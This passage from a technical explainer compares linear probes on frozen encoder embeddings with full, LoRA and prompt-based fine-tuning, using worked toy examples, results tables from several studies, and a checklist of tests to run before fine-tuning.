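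A removal test doesn't resolve label aliasing either. Suppose a polarity probe was trained only on plain phrases, and erasing everything it can read stops the model from treating "good" as favourable. The model needed something that was erased, but that could have been valence or polarity. To find out which, the experimenter has to include phrases such as "not bad" both when training the probe and when testing the model.

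## When is fine-tuning the encoder needed?

An encoder needs fine-tuning when no practical probe can learn a property from its frozen vectors with the available labels. This happens less often than poor results from a first probe suggest. On 11 text datasets described below, better prompts and more layers closed most of the gap between a linear probe and a fine-tuned encoder. Fine-tuning can improve results further because it changes the features themselves, but it can also damage features that other tasks rely on. A high score after fine-tuning is also weak evidence about what the original encoder represented.

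### What fine-tuning changes

Let $p$ be the probability of "favourable" that a two-class linear probe with weights $w$ gives a text, and let the label $y$ be 1 for favourable texts and 0 for the rest. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the embedding $h$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial h} = (p - y)\,w .$$

Fine-tuning passes this signal back into the encoder and changes its weights so that $h$ moves against the signal. If the probe gives "not bad" a probability of 0.5, the embedding moves along $+w$, towards the favourable side. Because all texts share the same encoder weights, fine-tuning can't move each embedding independently and has to change how the encoder computes features.

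A single weight can be enough. Suppose the encoder outputs word valence $v$, negation sign $n$ and a third coordinate, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v + cn)$, where $c$ is zero before fine-tuning. The third coordinate then depends only on valence, so a linear probe still can't recover polarity. If training raises $c$ to 1, it can, because for values of ±1

$$v \times n = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v + n) - v - n - 1 .$$

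Polarity now has a direction of its own in the embedding, with weights −1, −1 and 2.

An MLP probe could do this multiplication without changing the encoder. Fine-tuning works better when the useful details have become hard to extract from the vectors that the probe receives. It can change the early layers and the attention between tokens, so it can make the effect of a single "not" large enough to remain detectable after averaging over a long text. It can't add information that the text lacks, and it learns confounds as readily as a probe does, as the fine-tuned lie detectors in the previous section showed.

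### Full fine-tuning, adapters and partial fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the encoder and in a small output layer for the new task, called the head. The head has the same form as a probe.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, the encoder uses

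$$W' = W + BA ,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The rank $r$ is small, so the correction has only $r(d_1 + d_2)$ weights. With $r = 8$ and a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024, that is 16,384 weights instead of about a million. $B$ usually starts at zero, so that training begins from the original encoder. After training, an engineer can add $BA$ to $W$ once, and the adapted encoder then runs as fast as before.

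Partial fine-tuning updates only some of the original weights, such as the last few layers or one kind of matrix. A milder version updates all the weights but changes the encoder more slowly than the head. In the kidney study below, the encoder's learning rate was a tenth of the head's.

A fourth option is prompt-based fine-tuning, which needs no new head. The text goes into a template such as "[text] It was ___", and the encoder's existing word predictor fills the blank with a label word such as "great" or "terrible". Training updates all the weights to make the right word more probable.

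### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders compared

The largest jump comes from a study of negation. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 on 3.3 million pairs, each consisting of either two synonyms or a term and its dictionary definition. Training pulled the members of each pair together. In some versions, it also pushed a term away from "hard negatives", which are near-miss definitions made by applying simple rules to the correct one. One rule inserts "not" after the first verb, so that "is a warm-blooded vertebrate" becomes "is not a warm-blooded vertebrate".

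The negation test measured whether a term was more similar to its correct definitions than to negated ones. The other two tests measured the share of searches that returned the right text in the top ten results.

| Test | Frozen | Fine-tuned on pairs only | Fine-tuned with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated definitions (AUROC) | 0.470 | 0.528 | 0.980 |
| Finding a term's definition | 0.552 | 0.657 | 0.654 |
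| Finding a paraphrase of a noun phrase | 0.704 | 0.655 | 0.656 |

Ordinary pairs barely helped with negation, probably because they never required the encoder to tell a definition from its denial. (The encoder in the middle column also averaged its last four layers, but a version with that averaging and hard negatives reached 0.984, so the averaging isn't the reason.)

These results don't show that negation needed fine-tuning, because the frozen score of 0.470 comes from cosine similarity and Mohr and colleagues trained no probe on the frozen embeddings. Lin's probes detected negation and similar qualifications in frozen encoders fairly well, although similarity often didn't reflect them. As with the grammar probes, large differences in content can also keep a small but consistent effect of "not" from showing up in an AUROC.

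The score of 0.980 is easier to reach than it looks, because the same rules produced the training and test negatives. An encoder could do well by lowering the similarity of any definition with an inserted "not", whatever the term. In the small example, it would need only the negation sign $n$, not the product $v \times n$.

The reported gap between probing and fine-tuning is also large for kidney scans. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used 2,619 CT scans of 788 patients to predict whether a kidney was abnormal. They started from SuPreM, an encoder already trained to outline organs in abdominal scans. Linear probes on its five frozen stages had AUROCs between 0.482 and 0.605, while the best fine-tuned encoder reached 0.840.

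However, that encoder also received a separate model's map of the kidneys and suspected cysts and tumours. Without the map, fine-tuning reached about 0.71 on scans cropped to the kidneys and 0.63 on whole scans. Liang and colleagues don't state which input the probes received. If it was the whole scan, fine-tuning improved on the probes by only about 0.025. Averaging may also have lowered the probes' scores, since their input was averaged over the whole volume and the median lesion was only 1.2 cm across. The fine-tuned encoder also used an average, but it could learn features that remain detectable after averaging.

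Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, compared the two approaches more systematically, for semantic roles ("who did what to whom"). They trained four small language models on Wikipedia text, then gave them a question such as "Who took a walk?" followed by a sentence, and had a linear head mark where the answer starts and ends. The scores are F1, based on the words shared with the correct answer. To place the frozen model between an untrained one and a fully fine-tuned one, they calculated

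$$E = \frac{F_{\text{frozen}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{random}}} .$$

A score of 1 means the frozen model does as well as the fine-tuned one, and 0 means it does no better than one with random weights.

| Transformer weights | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers, not trained | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Pretrained layers, frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
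| Full fine-tuning | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Normalised score $E$ | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Stricter test, random layers | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Stricter test, pretrained layers | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |

The frozen model's F1 rises with model size, but the normalised score falls because larger models gain more from fine-tuning. The fall is therefore not evidence that larger models represent roles less well.

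In their "frozen" models, Griffiths and Musolesi froze the transformer layers but kept training the input vectors of all the tokens, partly because the models hadn't been pretrained on the marker that separates the question from the sentence. A stricter test trains only that marker's vector and the head. Pretraining's lead over random layers then shrinks from 12–19 points to 3–4 in the two larger models and isn't statistically significant in the two smaller ones. Using the stricter scores for the largest model would lower $E$ from 0.47 to about 0.10. This test may be too strict, since the model has to adapt to the input format through a single vector, but most of the original "frozen" advantage depended on retraining the input vectors.

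Full fine-tuning also changed the vectors in the models' deeper layers a great deal, while the early layers stayed close to the originals. The deeper layers' similarity to their pretrained versions fell to between 0.25 and 0.49, on a measure where 1 means identical apart from rotation and scale.

### Did the original encoder represent the property?

Success after fine-tuning doesn't show that the encoder held the property beforehand. In the toy encoder above, the third coordinate held only valence until training on the labels raised $c$. The final accuracy would be the same if the encoder had held polarity from the start.

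A useful baseline is the same architecture trained on the same labels from random weights. If that model does as well, the labels were enough to teach the property, and the fine-tuned score is no evidence about pretraining. Liang and colleagues ran this comparison with an outline of the kidneys as extra input. The AUROC was 0.768 when training started from SuPreM's pretrained weights and 0.541 when it started from random weights. The pretrained weights contributed far more than the frozen probes could recover.

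Pretraining doesn't always help this much. The VoCo encoder has the same architecture and was pretrained on 160,000 unlabelled scans, but it reached only 0.532 after fine-tuning, no better than random weights. SuPreM was pretrained on 9,200 scans, but they were abdominal scans with labelled organs.

Even if a pretrained encoder does much better after fine-tuning than one trained from random weights, that doesn't show that it already represented abnormality. It may have done so in a form that the probes couldn't read, or it may have represented only useful features, such as edges and organ shapes, from which it could learn abnormality with a few thousand labels. In the polarity example, an encoder that starts with $v$ and $n$ will learn their product much faster than a random one, although neither encoder represents the product at the start.

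Griffiths and Musolesi kept the transformer layers frozen in their random baseline. Their three conditions therefore don't show how well a model could learn semantic roles from the labels alone, so part of the largest model's score of 65.8 may not come from pretraining.

### How a new head can spoil good features

Fine-tuning usually starts with a good encoder and a head with random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) showed that this can damage the encoder. The gradient reaching the embedding is $(p - y)\,w$, where $p$ is the prediction, $y$ is the label and $w$ is the head's weights, so a random $w$ pushes the features in arbitrary directions until the head has improved. The features change mainly for inputs like those in the training data and stay closer to what they were for other inputs. The head is fitted to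 the changed features, so it works badly on the other inputs.

A similar small example shows how severe this problem can be. Let $x_1$ be the strength of praise in words typical of film reviews and $x_2$ the strength of praise in words typical of restaurant reviews, with negative values for complaints. The encoder computes one feature, $b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$, and the head multiplies it by $u$. The correct score is $x_1 + x_2$. The encoder starts with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the head gives exactly the correct score when $u = 1$.

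Suppose we now fine-tune $u$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ on film reviews alone, with squared error and very small steps. Because $x_2$ is always zero, $b_2$ never changes. The other two weights change while $u^2 - b_1^2$ stays constant, and training stops when $u\,b_1 = 1$, so the result depends on the head's initial weights.

| Head at the start | Head at the end | $b_1$ at the end | Score for film praise | Score for restaurant praise |
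|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trained first) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |
| −3 | −2.85 | −0.35 | 1 | −2.85 |

All four models classify film reviews perfectly, so a validation set of film reviews couldn't tell them apart. The last model scores restaurant praise as a complaint because its head started with the wrong sign and training reversed the film part of the feature, which was quicker than correcting the head.

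The remedy is to train the head first on frozen features, as an ordinary linear probe, and then fine-tune everything. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for linear networks with perfect pretrained features, this keeps the error on new kinds of input at zero, while starting with a random head gives a positive error throughout training. They also tested the method on image classifiers, using ten test sets that differed from the training data, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches. The table gives the average accuracy.

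| Method | Images like the training data | Different kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning with a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping fine-tuning earlier did not bring it up to the linear probe's accuracy on shifted images. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the best stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for the probe. Fine-tuning beat the probe on the two test sets that closely matched the training data, so the damage from fine-tuning matters mainly when new inputs differ substantially from that data.

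*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that the head-first method also beats standard fine-tuning on language models, on both familiar and shifted data. It changed the features less than standard fine-tuning did, as the theory predicts. Prompt-based fine-tuning avoids the problem differently, by reusing a trained word predictor.

Training the head first helps only if the head can learn something from the frozen features. For polarity on balanced phrases with only $v$ and $n$, logistic regression ends at $w = 0$. The signal to the encoder, $(p - y)\,w$, is then zero for every phrase. The head's gradient over the full dataset is also zero, so training on the full dataset at each step would stay stuck there. Training on small random batches would eventually move away, but training the head first would not have helped. Kumar and colleagues'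 satellite image dataset, where the linear probe reached only 49.1%, may be a milder case. The head-first method scored 51.8% and ordinary fine-tuning 56.5% on images from the training regions. They suspect that the pretrained features weren't good enough. Training the head first is therefore better suited to a probe that works fairly well than to one that fails completely.

### Lost abilities, compute and labels

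Fine-tuning for one purpose can make an encoder worse at another. In Mohr and colleagues' study, paraphrase search got worse mainly for phrases such as "electric car", where the reader has to supply the relation between the words (a car *powered by* electricity). The share of these searches that ranked the right paraphrase first fell from 35.6% to 19.4%. Training on synonyms and definitions taught the encoder which expressions mean the same, but apparently little about such relations. The sentiment head described earlier had a similar side effect but left the original embeddings intact.

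Updating fewer weights during fine-tuning may limit the loss of existing abilities. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) tested this on a simplified attention model that learns linear regression tasks. Fine-tuning all the weights on one task raised the model's error when it had to learn the opposite task from a few examples in its input. Updating only the value matrices, which determine what attention copies from each token, preserved more of this ability. The model is far simpler than a real encoder, so the result is only suggestive.

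Changing the encoder also affects everything built on it. A search index needs new embeddings for all its documents. Existing probes need new tests because they depend on the geometry of one version of the model, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out. An engineer can avoid both problems by keeping the old encoder and running the new one alongside it, but must then run two models.

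Fine-tuning can be quick. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer encoder from 2019, for a sentiment task in about two minutes on a graphics card. Storage adds up across many tasks, though. A full copy of the encoder takes 1.4 GB and a LoRA adapter about 3 MB, while a two-class linear probe on the encoder's 1,024-number vectors takes about 4 kB.

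Small training sets make fine-tuning erratic. With 64 labels, the standard deviation across Uddin and colleagues' runs reached 12 points on some datasets. In their main experiments, 20 of 264 LoRA runs and 4 of 264 full fine-tuning runs collapsed, meaning they did barely better than always predicting the most common label. No prompt-based run collapsed. Trying two learning rates and keeping the better one removed nearly all the failures, but choosing between them requires labelled validation data.

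A probe on the frozen model can help predict whether fine-tuning will generalise from a small training set. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took facts that language models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new name. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned all of a model's weights to give the new names for some places, such as "crab" for Paris, then tested it on places left out of the fine-tuning, such as Munich. The model could get these right only by using what it had already learned about continents.

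Mehri and Schütze did this for 70 relations in 11 models. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but success on new examples varied widely between relations. That success correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe had read the original answers before fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could state the original facts, how common the subjects were in text, and the numbers of answers and training examples. When the fine-tuned models made mistakes, their answers tended to match the probe's top predictions.

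So if a well-trained probe fails, fine-tuning the encoder on a few dozen examples may only make it memorise them. The study doesn't show what happens with thousands of labels, which would give the encoder more chance to learn a feature it lacked.

### When a probe does as well

Uddin and colleagues' main experiment compares probing and fine-tuning on the same encoder with the same labelled texts, across 11 datasets on topics such as sentiment, news and question types. They also tested a more elaborate classifier than ordinary probes on the frozen encoder. It uses 17 versions of each text (the original and 16 prompts written by a language model) and combines several classical classifiers that can be solved exactly, without gradient training. The table gives average accuracy.

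| Method | 64 labels | 512 labels | 8,192 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 77.32% | 87.21% | 91.32% |
| Linear probe, 16 prompts and 12 layers | not reported | 92.46% | 94.07% |
| Combined classifiers, frozen encoder | 91.30% | 93.77% | 94.99% |
| Full fine-tuning | 87.82% | 93.22% | 94.65% |
| LoRA | 88.35% | 93.42% | 94.63% |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 91.91% | 93.85% | 95.08% |

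With 512 labels, the plain probe is six points behind full fine-tuning. Adding prompts and using more layers reduces the gap to less than one point without changing the encoder's weights. Most of the gap therefore came from how the probe used the encoder's representations, and doesn't show that the encoder needs fine-tuning.

The results on these datasets overstate the combined classifiers' performance, because Uddin and colleagues had seen test results on them while designing the method. Six other datasets, most with more classes, give a cleaner comparison. On those, the many-prompt probe was 1.5 to 2.8 points behind full fine-tuning and LoRA. The combined classifiers were 0.53 points ahead of full fine-tuning with 512 labels and 0.39 points behind with 8,192. Prompt-based fine-tuning beat the combined classifiers by 0.51 and 1.30 points, respectively. Uddin and colleagues suggest that this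 remaining gap comes from adapting the representation, but they didn't test that directly.

CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is well formed, was the clearest exception. With 512 or more labels, every fine-tuning method beat the combined classifiers on it. With only 16 labels per class, full fine-tuning scored 69.88% and the combined classifiers 61.19%, but always answering "acceptable" would have scored about 69%.

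The frozen encoder wasn't reliably better on new kinds of text either. When both were trained on 512 film-review sentences and tested on longer reviews, an earlier version of the combined classifiers scored 91.44% and full fine-tuning scored 90.57%. Averaged over six different training sets, fine-tuning did better, scoring 91.10% to the classifiers' 90.17%. The large losses that Kumar and colleagues found on images don't appear here, perhaps because two sets of reviews differ less than a sketch and a photograph do.

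Probes also compare well with separate language models that monitor conversations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on artificial examples to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on real datasets, comparable to medium-sized language models that had been prompted or fine-tuned for the task. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) found that probes on a frozen Llama-3.2-3B beat several dedicated safety classifiers. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports similar results but notes that the competing language models had not been fine-tuned for the test data.

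These comparisons show that a probe can be the better choice, especially when the service already computes the vectors. They don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the probe and the alternative run on different models. Fine-tuning the model that serves users would change its answers, so a fine-tuned monitor normally has to be a separate model.

In a study of shop products, a fine-tuned encoder did better than a frozen one, but a simpler method did better still. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) assigned product names to categories used for price statistics. A logistic regression on frozen MiniLM embeddings had an F1 of 0.970, no better than one on word counts. The MiniLM classifier missed 4.4% of the products it should have found, mostly where other products shared the same key words. DistilBERT, a different small encoder, missed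 only 0.9% after fine-tuning. But a classifier based on short strings of characters was slightly better than DistilBERT and about 460 times as fast.

### Checks to run before fine-tuning

The following checks are ordered from least to most effort. Each rules out one possible cause of poor probe performance that fine-tuning either wouldn't fix or would fix with more effort than necessary.

1. Ask two people to label a sample of the texts without any extra context. If they often disagree, the labels are noisy or the text doesn't settle the answer. Fine-tuning can't help with either.

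2. Fit a logistic regression to word counts or short character strings. If it matches the probe, the embedding adds little for this task. On accident reports from industries outside the training data, *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026) found frozen embeddings only slightly better than weighted word counts on average, and worse on one of the collections. If the word counts clearly win, the wording contains a cue that the embedding has made hard to read, and the simple classifier may be all that the task needs.

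3. Score the probe separately on cases where a likely confound disagrees with the label, such as negated phrases with new adjectives. This rules out a shortcut in the training data. If the probe fails there, collect more of those cases first, because a fine-tuned encoder would learn the same shortcut.

4. Plot the probe's score against the number of labels, with several strengths of the penalty on large weights, and train it on a control task. A flat curve and a good control score make a shortage of labels or a training fault unlikely. If the curve is still rising, the fits in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* can help to estimate whether more labels or a larger encoder would reduce the error more cheaply.

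5. Try other layers, tokens and ways of pooling, and put the text into a few prompts. This rules out a probe in the wrong place.

6. Train a small MLP probe and, if the labels allow it, an attention probe on the frozen token vectors. Success rules out missing information, and the probe may already be good enough to use. If the judgement concerns two texts, try a model that reads them together before retraining one that reads them apart.

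If the probe still fails, a LoRA adapter is a sensible first way to fine-tune the encoder, since removing it restores the original. The head should start from the best linear probe, unless that probe does no better than guessing. The trial should include training a randomly initialized copy of the encoder in full on the same labels, and testing the encoder on its other tasks before and after fine-tuning.
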